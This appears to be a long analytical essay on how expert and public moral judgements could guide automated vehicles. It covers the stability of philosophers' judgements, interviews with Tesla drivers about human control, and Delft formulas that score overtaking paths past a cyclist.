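If ethicists are to write the framework, it matters whether their judgements are steadier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this by showing professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Push, a bystander can stop the boxcar by pushing a hiker into its path. In Switch, the bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.

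In a reply to critics, Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 73% of the philosophers who saw a Push case first rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. The order also seemed to affect their principles. When asked later, 46% of the first group and 62% of the second endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect.

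Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a larger experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. They added Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, and a choice between two rescue programmes. In one version of this choice, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody. Half the participants read that 200 "would be saved", and the other half read that 600 would die.

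Half of the participants also received instructions to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The results were:

- *Order.* Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Philosophers shifted about as much as the other academics.
- *Wording.* Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description counted deaths, but only 32% when it counted people saved. The other academics went from 83% to 43%.
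- *Specialists.* Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the pair the same was 26% with Switch first and 56% with Push or Drop first. This looks larger than the shift among other philosophers, but the difference could be chance.
- *Reflection.* People in the reflection group took about twice as long, and order and wording affected them just as much.

The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that one result from 2012 did not replicate. The order of the cases no longer clearly affected philosophers' support for double effect, which was 59% in one order and 62% in the other. Philosophers' views on principles may therefore be steadier than their judgements about cases, although seeing Push instead of Drop did change their answers about a different principle, on harming people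 face to face.

Because the wording was randomly assigned, the gap between 79% and 32% means that at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other version. The true share could be higher, because any people who respond to the wording in the opposite direction cancel out others in the group totals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups can't accurately estimate how far such effects extend. Researchers need to show the same person both versions to find out.

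### Replies and later experiments

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that people may learn something from the first case and reasonably apply it to the second. They also pointed out that order affects perception, which nobody takes as a reason to stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel doubts that a specialist learns anything new about the trolley problem from a short questionnaire, and thinks the size of the effect is what matters. In these experiments, the order of the cases shifted about 10 to 20% of opinions.

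Regina Rini found the result puzzling for another reason. Peter Singer wouldn't need to work out whether we must save a drowning child, because he has given the same answer for decades. Philosophers who are swayed by the order of the cases may therefore never have settled on a view, which does little harm if they don't build theories on those judgements. Schwitzgebel replied that philosophers who claimed stable opinions were swayed just as much. Rini answered that this claim may not mean much, because few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable.

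Car experts are less likely than Singer to have an answer ready. Participant 18 in the Swiss project preferred to do less harm, all else being equal, but admitted, "I've not thought about this enough".

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later paper by Horvath and Wiegmann, reports results slightly more favourable to ethicists. It describes a preregistered test of five kinds of bias in moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, irrelevant changes affected both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Both were swayed by how a rescue programme was described. In another case, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's judgements depended on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, but the philosophers showed no significant effect. Horvath and Wiegmann consider this a real advantage,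 though nobody could have predicted which biases philosophers would resist.

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In one study, participants judged the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart, and some of them reversed their verdicts. *How stable are moral judgments* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports that the researchers tested three possible explanations and found no evidence for any of them. One was that sacrificial dilemmas are unusually hard, but judgements about them were about as stable as other moral judgements. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) reports that the changes couldn't easily be explained by people changing their minds in light of reasons.

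Landy, Lemli and colleagues also found, in six studies reported in *Moral preference reversals*, that people's view of which of two acts is morally better can reverse when researchers ask for it in a different but equivalent way. This is a concern for the Delft ranking of the policymaker above the passenger, because a shift of 20 percentage points would roughly reverse its 10 to 7 split.

### Two readings of a changed answer

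Experts who supply reasons for a car to track should meet the same standard as the car, which is that their answers should change only when the relevant facts do. Suppose an expert wants the car to hit the boulder and kill its one passenger rather than hit the pedestrian, then changes the answer on hearing that there are five passengers. If the number of deaths matters, this expert is a more reliable guide than one who ignores the extra four people. But if the expert changes the answer only because the interviewer now talks about "saving the passenger" instead of "killing the pedestrian", the facts haven't changed. A designer who relied on that answer would make the car's behaviour depend on the interviewer's wording.

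Most of the changes in the Swiss interviews followed a change of fact, which favours the first reading. But the experts disagreed about which facts are relevant. Several thought it decisive that a pedestrian was on the wrong side of the road. Participant 41 rejected the idea of a wrong side, because it takes public space away from people on foot. As *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out, calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself part of a moral theory, though nearly all theories treat some factors as irrelevant, such as the order in which two questions are asked. The age of a victim is much more contested.

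Some of the 16 experts might also have changed an answer without any new fact. Suppose an expert has a 15% chance of giving a different answer when somebody simply asks again. Over two crashes, the chance of at least one change is:

$$1-0.85^2\approx 0.28$$

That would be about 11 of the 40 experts. The 15% is invented, and the Swiss interviews can't provide a real figure because nobody was asked the same question twice.

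### A test that would tell them apart

A better study would interview each expert twice, a few weeks apart:

1. Before describing any crash, ask which details should matter, such as the number of people or who broke a traffic rule.
2. Have the expert judge a dozen or so short cases in random order.
3. In the second interview, repeat some cases exactly, move some to a different place in the order, reword some, and change one fact in the others.
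4. At the end of each interview, let the expert revise any answer.

The exact repeats show how often answers change for no reason, and the researchers can compare everything else with that. Here are some invented results:

| What differs in the second interview | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Order of the cases | 12% |
| Wording | 30% |
| Number of people | 45% |

These experts' judgements would depend on the numbers involved and hardly at all on the order of the cases, but the effect of wording would be a serious problem. A designer could use their view on numbers only if it stayed much the same when the cases were worded in several ways.

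The first step lets researchers judge experts by their own standards. If an expert says that age should never matter and then changes an answer because a victim is a child, the expert has made a mistake, whichever moral theory is true. The last step deals with Horne and Livengood's objection. Everybody has seen all the cases by the end of an interview. If people who saw them in different orders still disagree after a chance to revise their answers, learning during the interview is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

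Memory is harder to deal with, because experts who recall their first answer may repeat it to look consistent. The interviews should therefore be weeks apart and contain many similar cases. Interviewing each expert once, with two groups seeing the cases in different orders, would avoid this problem but require far more people. Researchers would need roughly 150 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 24% versus 45%, whereas the Swiss team found 46.

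None of the Swiss interviews, Delft interviews, repertory grids or weapon panels included a test like this. The panels came closest, but they had no comparison group. Nearly all the Swiss experts heard about the two pedestrians before the boulder. Milford and colleagues acknowledge a possible order bias and expect it to be minimal. That may be too optimistic, because an expert who has just discussed whether a pedestrian was at fault could well still be thinking about fault when considering the boulder. They also say they tailored each follow-up to avoid order and framing bias, but the tailoring mainly makes such bias impossible to measure.

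According to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, researchers who survey people to set moral goals for AI systems almost always survey them only once. The Swiss project expected its method to make judgements somewhat more stable, and Elger (2025), in *Interviews on AV ethics with Swiss and international experts*, lists the hypothesis that explicit reflection on principles makes expert reasoning more robust. The philosophers' results give reason to doubt this, although being challenged in an interview is a stronger prompt to reflect than a 15-second delay.

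### Whether crash dilemmas are too rare to matter

This effort would be wasted if cars hardly ever faced such choices. In the first Swiss paper, nine of the 24 experts named collisions as a major ethical challenge, while six thought dilemmas of this kind would be too rare to take seriously. Suryana and colleagues make the related complaint that ethical models often concentrate on rare emergencies and neglect the conflicts that cars meet every day.

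The usual reply is that rare events still happen. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, argue that other road users will make some collisions unavoidable however good the automated car is. The number of dilemmas depends on how many miles automated cars drive. Suppose they meet a real dilemma once every 100 million miles. Waymo's cars, driving two million miles a week in 2025, would have met dilemmas at a rate of about one a year. If automated cars did all the driving in the United States, about three trillion miles a year, they would meet about 30,000 a year.

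This answers the objection that the dilemmas are rare, but not the objection that they are unrealistic. The dilemmas present a choice between two certain deaths, whereas a real car has only uncertain estimates of where people are and where they will move, and it can brake while steering. Three of the six experts whom Milford and colleagues classed as evasive said something like this. Participant 6 rejected both options and wanted the car to decide by "risk distribution" and several principles, which is a view about design and arguably a better one than either option.

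A manufacturer could also program the car to brake hard and stay in its lane, without asking anyone to judge cases like the one about Nelson Mandela. Several of the experts who put rules first would approve. But adopting this rule would still settle the boulder case, by sparing the pedestrian and letting the passenger die, and the three experts who put the occupants first would reject it.

The same question of who should bear the risk comes up on ordinary journeys. Milford and colleagues mention a Google patent for positioning a car within its lane so as to reduce its own risk. A car that keeps away from lorries by driving closer to cyclists makes its passengers slightly safer and the cyclists less safe, and it may do so many times a day. Interviewers could ask experts how much extra danger to a cyclist, if any, they would accept to halve a small danger to the passenger. Engineers could use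 the answer far more often than a judgement about the boulder, though the question would need the same checks on order and wording.

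## Experts compared with drivers and other users

Nearly everyone questioned in the studies so far was a specialist, but how close a car should pass to a cyclist matters to cyclists and passengers as well as engineers. Comparing the experts' answers with those of people who use the systems is one way to see what the studies missed.

The Delft group has also studied users. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with Tesla drivers. The drivers used Autopilot, mostly on highways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which also made turns and drove in cities. Both are level 2 systems, which need constant supervision.

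### What the Tesla interviews covered

Sina Nordhoff had interviewed 103 drivers for an earlier project on why people switch such systems off. The team excluded four interviews in German, leaving 99. Nordhoff found the drivers through Tesla groups on sites such as Reddit and Facebook, and then through referrals. Tesla decided who could use FSD Beta, partly based on a safety score. The sample is therefore mostly keen owners whom the company considered careful, and if their attention drifts, other drivers' attention probably does too.

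The interviews never mentioned meaningful human control, so the team had to look for tracking and tracing in answers to other questions. For tracking, they considered only safety, and only what drivers and the manufacturer expected of four features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and lane keeping. A program searched the transcripts for combinations of words such as "emergency" and "braking" close together. The researchers then asked two questions about each passage:

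- Did the feature behave as Tesla describes it?
- Did the driver feel safe and trust it?

For lane keeping and blind spot monitoring, the answer to both questions was yes in more than 80% of passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings did worse. Drivers credited them with preventing crashes, but also described cars that braked when nothing was in the way or missed debris on the road. Drivers sometimes disliked a feature even when it worked as Tesla intended. One car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. Another braked for a turning car 200 metres ahead, and its driver worried about being hit from behind.

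The team found no passage in which a feature failed and the driver still felt positive about it. This is limited evidence because the failure and the feeling were both coded from the driver's own account, and drivers can't report a failure they didn't notice. The search also missed some complaints. For example, "it slammed on the brakes for nothing" would not have matched the search for emergency braking, which required a word such as "emergency" or "urgent".

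### Responsibility, trust and readiness

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues treated the driver as the responsible human, because Tesla's instructions do. They took their criteria from the same instructions and grouped the answers inductively:

| What Tesla requires | What drivers talked about (number of drivers) |
|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Using both hands (39), using one hand (13), differences between Autopilot and FSD Beta (16) |
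| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings (17), attention on highways (7), differences between the two systems (26) |
| Being ready to intervene | Control of the wheel (19), control of the pedals (10), differences between the two systems (28) |
| Keeping responsibility | Agreeing that they are responsible (19) |

Drivers who compared the systems generally said they trusted Autopilot more and so were less ready to intervene. One said of Autopilot, "I'm enjoying the ride versus driving pretty much." They kept their hands and feet ready with FSD Beta, which they considered riskier. People supervising a system may therefore be less prepared for a failure when it seems to work well. Some drivers, however, said automation made them more alert because they could look around instead of concentrating on the lane.

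The team treated keeping hands on the wheel as a sign of knowledge, but a driver can know the rule and ignore it. One driver rested their hands under the wheel on highways and jiggled it whenever the car prompted them. The tracing analysis didn't use the questionnaire's factual questions, such as whether Autopilot makes driving autonomous, which would have tested knowledge more directly.

The evidence on responsibility is also thin. Nineteen drivers accepted responsibility, and the article doesn't report what the other 80 thought. The team kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so four drivers could have rejected responsibility without appearing in the results. One driver who accepted it said that a driver who blamed Autopilot would lose in court, which is a prediction about liability and not necessarily a moral view.

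Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system is fully under meaningful human control. The drivers' accounts of lower readiness support the tracing part of this conclusion. But no second coder checked the analysis, and Nordhoff had collected the interviews by 2023, so they describe old software.

### Concerns that only one group raised

Here are the drivers' published answers beside the 18 experts' thirteen categories:

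| Who raised it | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Both groups | Safety, comfort, acceptance, efficiency, interaction with other traffic, continuous monitoring, takeovers, vigilance |
| Mainly experts | Fairness, environmental impact, cultural adaptation, social appropriateness, traffic rules (drivers mentioned the law mostly in connection with their own hands) |
| Only drivers | Fatigue and mental effort, seeing on screen what the car detects, help for people with poor sight, alarms caused by software faults |

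The second row provides little evidence about drivers, because the analysis covered only safety features and Tesla's instructions and would have left out any comments on, for example, fairness to cyclists. The third row is better evidence of a gap in the experts' list, although the experts were asked about manoeuvres, not about living with a particular car.

One driver with no vision on the right side valued the blind spot display for that reason and doubted they could get through Atlanta without Autopilot. None of the thirteen categories covers this case, in which the car both helps and endangers the driver by taking them to places where supervising it may be hardest.

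Experts and drivers also differed on vigilance. Only one expert raised it, while dozens of drivers discussed it. These counts aren't comparable, because the interviewer had asked drivers directly about their hands, eyes and readiness, but the content of the answers is. Expert 14 said that designers shouldn't rely on continuous alertness, and the drivers described when alertness drops. Suryana and colleagues use these descriptions, which provide information missing from the experts' list, to suggest stricter reminders on highways, where drivers trust the car most, and fewer in cities.

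The two groups also disagreed about who should keep the car safe. Expert 9 wanted designers to provide a fallback for when users stop paying attention. The Tesla drivers who discussed responsibility said it was their own. Tesla requires every driver to accept responsibility before using Autopilot, so they may partly have been repeating what the company had told them.

### Reported control and measured behaviour

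Drivers who say they are in control may be wrong, and interviews can't show this. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 people from the Delft student and research community in a driving simulator. The car overtook slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, and participants could only steer. In every automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider, and the participant had to prevent the crash.

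Each participant did eight automated runs, four in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the car applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, the car steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely, and resumed steering after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

After each run, participants rated statements about control, understanding and responsibility from 1 to 10. The team had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the participants' measured behaviour:

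| Rating | Behaviour that should have gone with a high rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car understood my intentions | Less opposing force at the wheel, fewer takeovers | Supported for opposing force only |
| I had sufficient control | Faster reactions, lower peak force, fewer steering reversals, smoother driving, more time before a collision | None supported; *slower* reactions went with higher ratings |
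| I understood the car | Less opposing force, fewer steering reversals | Neither supported |
| We were working together | Less opposing force, lower peak force, fewer steering reversals, fewer takeovers | None supported |
| I felt responsible | More takeovers, larger departures from the car's planned path | Neither supported |

With 15 tests, a result or two can look significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.003. The link between opposing force and feeling understood is below this threshold (p = 0.001), but the surprising link between slower reactions and a stronger sense of control is not (p = 0.014). Participants reacted faster in shared control, where they also tended to feel more in control, which counts against complacency as an explanation for the slow reactions. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction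 needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge.

Even the supported report was accurate only about how the wheel felt, because the car followed a recorded path and had no model of drivers' intentions. A manufacturer could probably raise the ratings by softening the steering, without making the car respond to more of the driver's reasons. Drivers' survey reports that their car understands them are therefore poor evidence of tracking.

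Participants felt responsible in both modes, and their ratings were not clearly related to how often they intervened. The researchers had told them that they would need to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and George and colleagues think this was enough to make them accept responsibility. The Tesla drivers had received similar instructions. The participants' acceptance of responsibility shows that they knew their assigned role, but not that they could have prevented a crash.

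The missing links may partly be due to the small sample, the single question for each concept, and measurements averaged over whole runs. Participants' comments suggest that particular moments, such as the car returning to its lane too early, mattered more. The coding of these comments also had problems, as two coders agreed on 38 of 57 factors, which gave a Cohen's kappa of −0.20 but an AC1 of 0.54. Kappa was so low because the coders never agreed that a factor was absent.

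Interviews with drivers would be more useful alongside recordings of what they did. Tesla collected driving data from cars in its FSD Beta programme, so it could have compared drivers' accounts of their readiness to intervene with their actual interventions.

### Experts and the public in the same study

*A comparison of the views of experts and the public* (Swain, Truelove and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 11 experts on automated vehicles and eight focus groups with 34 members of the public. Most people in both groups were enthusiastic, and a minority in each was sceptical. The study's twelve themes include cybersecurity, the loss of driving skills and the danger of mixing automated cars with ordinary ones. The Delft list has no separate category for any of these three.

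The experts spoke alone while the public spoke in groups, where people can pick up each other's worries. Any difference between their answers could therefore come from the format. *Exploring the acceptance of connected and automated vehicles* avoids this problem by using focus groups for both transport experts and non-experts in Italy, Germany and Spain.

*Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu, compared focus groups of ordinary citizens with interviews of military experts. Both groups discussed how machine decisions about life and death differ from human ones, who would answer for a war crime, and whether to develop autonomous weapons. Pekarev titles part of the comparison "Unity in Uncertainty", but the research question was where the two groups' opinions *converge*, which makes agreement easier to find than disagreement.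 The data also date from 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made drones a familiar part of war, so both groups might answer differently today.

Firefighters are experts in the task but usually not in the technology. *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* (Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, 2024) reports on three focus groups with 11 fire service staff. The first group, three incident commanders from innovation projects, already knew about AI. For the other two groups, the researchers added a short introduction to AI and two scenarios. In one scenario, sensors track firefighters' stress during a large fire.

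The researchers sorted the answers into 28 codes and then 13 themes. Participants worried about depending on systems that might fail and about losing control of their own decisions. They also noticed consequences that an AI specialist could easily miss. For example, stress data might let somebody else decide whether a firefighter is still fit for the job. The team that seems strongest may also be the wrong one to send, because less experienced people need chances to learn.

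No participant mentioned a positive effect on autonomy. The scenarios may have contributed, since the researchers wrote them to bring out conflicts between values and gave the AI more independence in a second version. Participants also identified the most effects for firefighters, commanders and dispatchers, who were the main groups taking part. Mioch and colleagues don't find this surprising, as the scenarios were about those groups. Still, the result suggests that a panel will describe its own members' concerns in the most detail, and the same could be true of 18 vehicle experts.

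### Who counts as an expert, and with what authority

A software engineer may know how an automated system works, a fire commander the job it is supposed to do, and a cyclist what it is like to live with. Each could reasonably be called an expert on some part of the system. Pekarev's thesis includes military experts partly as future users of the weapons, so they combine two of these roles.

The best argument for consulting technical specialists is that users rarely see rare failures. One Tesla driver described a 7,500-mile trip, almost all of it on Autopilot, as "pretty much flawless". Even if nothing dangerous happened, the trip would not show that the car was safe. A car with a dangerous failure every 3,000 miles on average would be far too dangerous, but it would still have about an 8% chance of completing such a trip without one (by the same calculation as for the 18 interviews). A specialist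 with data from a whole fleet can detect much rarer problems, and may foresee some that haven't happened yet.

Users know some failure modes. One driver reported that strong sunlight blinded a side camera, and another that the car drove straight on in a lane that had become a turning lane. Engineers need such reports because they can't test every road. Specialists can better judge how often a failure occurs and what causes it, while users can describe what it is like and how they react.

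Relying on specialists can be criticized because their backgrounds may be narrow, as in the mostly academic Delft sample, and because they may have a professional stake in the subject. An industry consultant may gain when the public accepts automated cars, and a researcher's funding may depend on the topic. Nothing suggests that any of the 18 interviewees slanted their answers, but the interviews couldn't have detected it. Tesla owners who join fan groups have a stake too, so replacing experts with users doesn't remove this possible source of bias.

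The more serious objection is that nobody chose the experts to speak for the people affected. When the experts ranked the people in the Delft cyclist scenario, none put the passenger first. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu in which participants favoured cars that protect their occupants at all costs. The two results suggest that specialists and the public may weigh the same interests differently, though they don't contradict each other, because the passenger in the cyclist scenario only risked being late.

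### Experts propose and the public weighs

A natural reply is to have specialists list what the car should consider, because they know what can go wrong, and to let the public decide how much each consideration counts.

Two studies by a Dutch team come close to such a comparison. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) took 11 attributes, such as physical harm and legality, from biomedical ethics and moral psychology. They asked 100 people on a university campus to rate each attribute's relevance in various traffic scenarios and to add any that were missing. Participants added environmental harm and energy efficiency. The importance of four attributes, including physical harm and legality, differed between emergencies and ordinary driving.

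In the next step, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, asked 89 Dutch university students to make 24 choices between two actions by a car, with the status quo as a third option. The options differed on six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, legality, environmental harm, and whether the person at risk had already had the chance of a full life. The team then estimated a weight for each attribute. Each option *x* gets a score *U*(*x*) from its weighted attributes, and the model predicts how often people will choose it over the alternatives:

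$$P(x)=\frac{e^{U(x)}}{\sum_y e^{U(y)}}$$

Under the model, people choosing between two options would pick the one that scored a point higher about 73% of the time.

The model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly. Guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, or about half the time if students almost never chose the status quo. The weights therefore partly reflect the students' preferences but leave many choices unexplained. The model also uses one set of weights for the whole group, so it can't show whether some students cared mostly about the law and others mostly about harm.

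This differs somewhat from the proposed division of work, because the original list came from theory rather than interviews with specialists, and students can't stand in for the public. Reed Mobility's *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023) reached more people, with a survey of more than 2,000 participants, two workshops and an advisory panel. According to the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, the project asked the public to help set "ethical red lines" for self-driving vehicles. None of these studies asked a representative sample of the people affected to weigh a list drawn from expert interviews.

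The Dutch results also suggest that the division shouldn't be too strict. Participants without special expertise proposed environmental harm, which was not on the researchers' starting list and which only one of the 18 Delft experts raised. Whoever writes the list also limits what the public can weigh. Arrival time was on the first Dutch list but not among the six attributes in the second study, so the students could not say how much a delay should count. A fair procedure would let the public add items before weighing them.

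It would also have to settle whose weights count. If 80% of a sample mainly drive and 20% mainly cycle, the average weight on delay will mostly reflect the drivers' preferences, even though the cyclists bear most of the physical risk. Publishing separate weights for each group would at least show the conflict. Deciding between them would still require a rule for protecting a minority from the majority's preferences, and neither a survey nor an expert panel can give such a rule authority.

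## Using the elicited reasons to score and test driving decisions

A car's planning software can use weights only if it has scores to multiply them by. The design map for military systems listed requirements without numbers, but the Delft group has gone on to write some of its experts' reasons as formulas. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) used three such formulas to compare paths past a slow cyclist. *CARE-Drive* instead gave an AI model all thirteen categories of reasons as text.

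### Three reasons as formulas

The formulas cover the three people from the cyclist scenario: the policymaker, the cyclist and the passenger, whom the team now calls the driver. Each formula gives 1 if the car fully satisfies that person's reason, and less the further the car departs from it. With the distances and times from a companion paper, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, they are:

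- *Policymaker (stay in lane).* The score is 1 in the car's own lane and $e^{-0.2x}$ when the car is $x$ metres past the centre line.
- *Driver (avoid delay).* The score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After $t$ seconds it is $e^{-0.2(t-10)}$, but it returns to 1 whenever the car is more than 12 metres away.
- *Cyclist (safety and comfort).* The score is 1 if the car is more than 8 metres away and $e^{-0.2(8-d)}$ at a shorter distance $d$. Once the car has spent $t$ seconds that close, and $t$ exceeds 5, the score also shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.2(t-5)}$.

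(The companion paper prints the cyclist's distance formula with the subtraction reversed, which would reward a car for getting closer. The trajectory study has it the right way round.)

These are the scores in four situations. In the two passing cases, the car has spent less than 5 seconds close to the cyclist:

| What the car is doing | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following 6 m behind, for 15 seconds so far | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
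| Passing 1.5 m from the cyclist, without crossing the line | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Passing 3.5 m from the cyclist, 1.75 m past the line | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Following 13 m behind, for 20 minutes so far | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a car that stays 13 metres behind the cyclist all the way to the office gets full marks from everybody, even though the passenger misses the meeting. The driver's formula measures how long the car has been close to the cyclist, which usually correlates with delay but isn't the same as delay. A planner that simply maximised these scores would drop back and stay there.

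The cyclist's formula has a different weakness, which is that it poorly measures how safe a cyclist feels. Eight metres is a sensible distance for following, but the simulated road is only 7 metres wide, so no overtaking car can stay that far away. The formula also gives close and wide passes similar scores, and even a car touching the cyclist would score 0.20. This wouldn't cause a collision, because the planner rules those out separately.

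### From scores to a choice of path

To score a whole path $T$, Suryana and colleagues average each person's score over time, which gives $F_i(T)$ for person $i$. They then combine the averages using weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_i w_i F_i(T)$$

$B(w)$ is the balance function, which is meant to prevent anyone from being neglected. The full version also allows each person several reasons, each with its own weight, but in the example everyone has one reason.

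The simulated cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues say the small-gap pass shows limited concern for the cyclist, whom most of the experts had put first.

A rough calculation with the numbers above suggests why it won. If passing takes 2 seconds of a 20-second path and every other moment scores 1, the wide pass raises the cyclist's average from 0.927 to 0.941 (about 0.013 before rounding) and lowers the policymaker's from 1 to 0.970 (about 0.030). The wide pass would score higher overall only if the cyclist had more than twice the policymaker's weight.

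Averaging over time is part of the cause, because 18 uneventful seconds can outweigh two frightening ones. For safety, the worst moment on a path is probably a better measure than the average. The version in Suryana's dissertation allows other ways of combining the moments but also uses the average.

When the team varied the weights, weighting the cyclist heavily favoured the large gap, and weighting the policymaker heavily favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly switch the choice. Suryana and colleagues say that the scores are meant to expose such tensions, and don't claim that the winning path is right.

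### What the balance function does

The balance function compares the weights with an ideal set $w^*$, normally equal weights for all $n$ people:

$$B(w)=\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i-w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right)\min_i\frac{w_i}{w_i^*}$$

It equals 1 for equal weights and 0 if anyone's weight is zero. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives about 0.40, although both the paper and the dissertation report 0.487.

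More importantly, the path $T$ doesn't appear in the formula. For a given set of weights, $B$ multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it can't change which path wins. It doesn't penalize a path for treating the cyclist badly as long as the cyclist's *weight* is fair. Adjusting the balance function therefore wouldn't change the choice, although the team suggests that designers who want strict obedience to the law may need to adjust it as well as the weights. When one weight is zero, every path scores zero and the planner has no basis for choosing between them, even if the other two people clearly prefer the same path.

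Because the function's ideal is equal weights, it also penalises putting the cyclist first. A designer could change the ideal to match the experts' order, but would then need exact weights. A simpler way to penalise paths that neglect someone would be to reject any path on which the lowest of the three people's scores is too low.

### An order of priority is not a set of weights

The interviews produced at most an order: cyclist, then policymaker, then passenger. Infinitely many sets of weights fit that order, and they can lead to different decisions. Here is an example with invented average scores:

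| | Small-gap pass | Large-gap pass | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's score | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Policymaker's score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Driver's score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Total with weights 0.40, 0.35, 0.25** | **0.78** | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| **Total with weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.10** | 0.72 | **0.77** | 0.75 |
| **Total with weights 0.50, 0.40, 0.10** | 0.75 | 0.76 | **0.78** |

All three sets of weights give the cyclist the most weight and the driver the least, yet each leads to a different path. Between the last two rows, a tenth of the total weight moves from the cyclist to the policymaker, and as a result the car stays behind the bicycle.

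The order of the reasons can also be strict, which no weighted sum expresses well. If safety strictly comes first, the planner should discard every path that isn't safe enough, then compare the rest on legality and delay. This is closer to the principle the Delft team drew from the interviews, and it avoids trading a cyclist's safety for a passenger's time. But it requires a definition of "safe enough", which the interviews didn't provide either.

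According to the conclusions of Suryana's dissertation, the cyclist's safety consistently received the highest weight in the trajectory evaluation. But in the chapter on that evaluation, Suryana uses equal weights for the main result, varies them to see the effect, and lists the lack of a principled way to set them as a limitation. Surveys in which people choose between actions, such as the Dutch survey of 89 students, can estimate weights, and Suryana calls them a useful complement. The estimates would fit only if the survey measured harm and delay the same way the car does.

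### Where the formulas came from

The interviews determined which people to consider and roughly what each wants. They also influenced the policymaker's formula, which lowers the score gradually because experts preferred a car that overtakes gently and returns to its lane promptly.

The distances and times came from studies of cyclists and drivers, and the team chose the constant 0.2 itself. For the shape of the curves, Suryana and colleagues cite research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how people misjudge probabilities, which is only distantly related to how a cyclist feels about a car 6 metres behind. The dissertation acknowledges that the team chose the shape for conceptual clarity and that it still needs to be tested in experiments.

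The group's papers also use different limits. The companion paper sets the limit for tolerating close following at 5 seconds for a cyclist and 10 for a driver, while *CARE-Drive* uses 10 and 15. Both cite the same field test for the cyclist's limit. After 9 seconds of close following, the cyclist's comfort would be 0.45 with the 5-second limit and the maximum of 1 with the 10-second limit.

The expert interviews did collect data that could have helped. In questions 14 to 19, experts watched a car overtake the cyclist by crossing partly into the opposite lane. They imagined themselves as the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker in turn, and rated from 0 to 100 how far the car considered their intention at seven moments. These ratings could show whether a policymaker's satisfaction falls gradually as the car crosses the line or drops to zero at once. They would need to be interpreted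 carefully, because the questionnaire printed in the dissertation describes this video with text from the staying-behind scenario, in which the car ignores the passenger's wish to arrive on time.

Most of the thirteen categories still have no scoring formula. Rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and safety are easy to score because they have obvious measurements, such as distance and time. A formula for social appropriateness would require data on how threatened pedestrians feel when a car approaches at various speeds. Fairness is even harder to score because it depends on how the car treats people across many journeys, while a planner scores one path at a time.

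### A supervisory layer that triggers replanning

Suryana and colleagues also use the formulas while the car is moving. In their design, described in a chapter of the dissertation, a planner proposes a path and a controller steers the car along it. A supervisory layer recalculates the three scores at every time step, and if any score falls below 0.7, the planner has to search for a new path.

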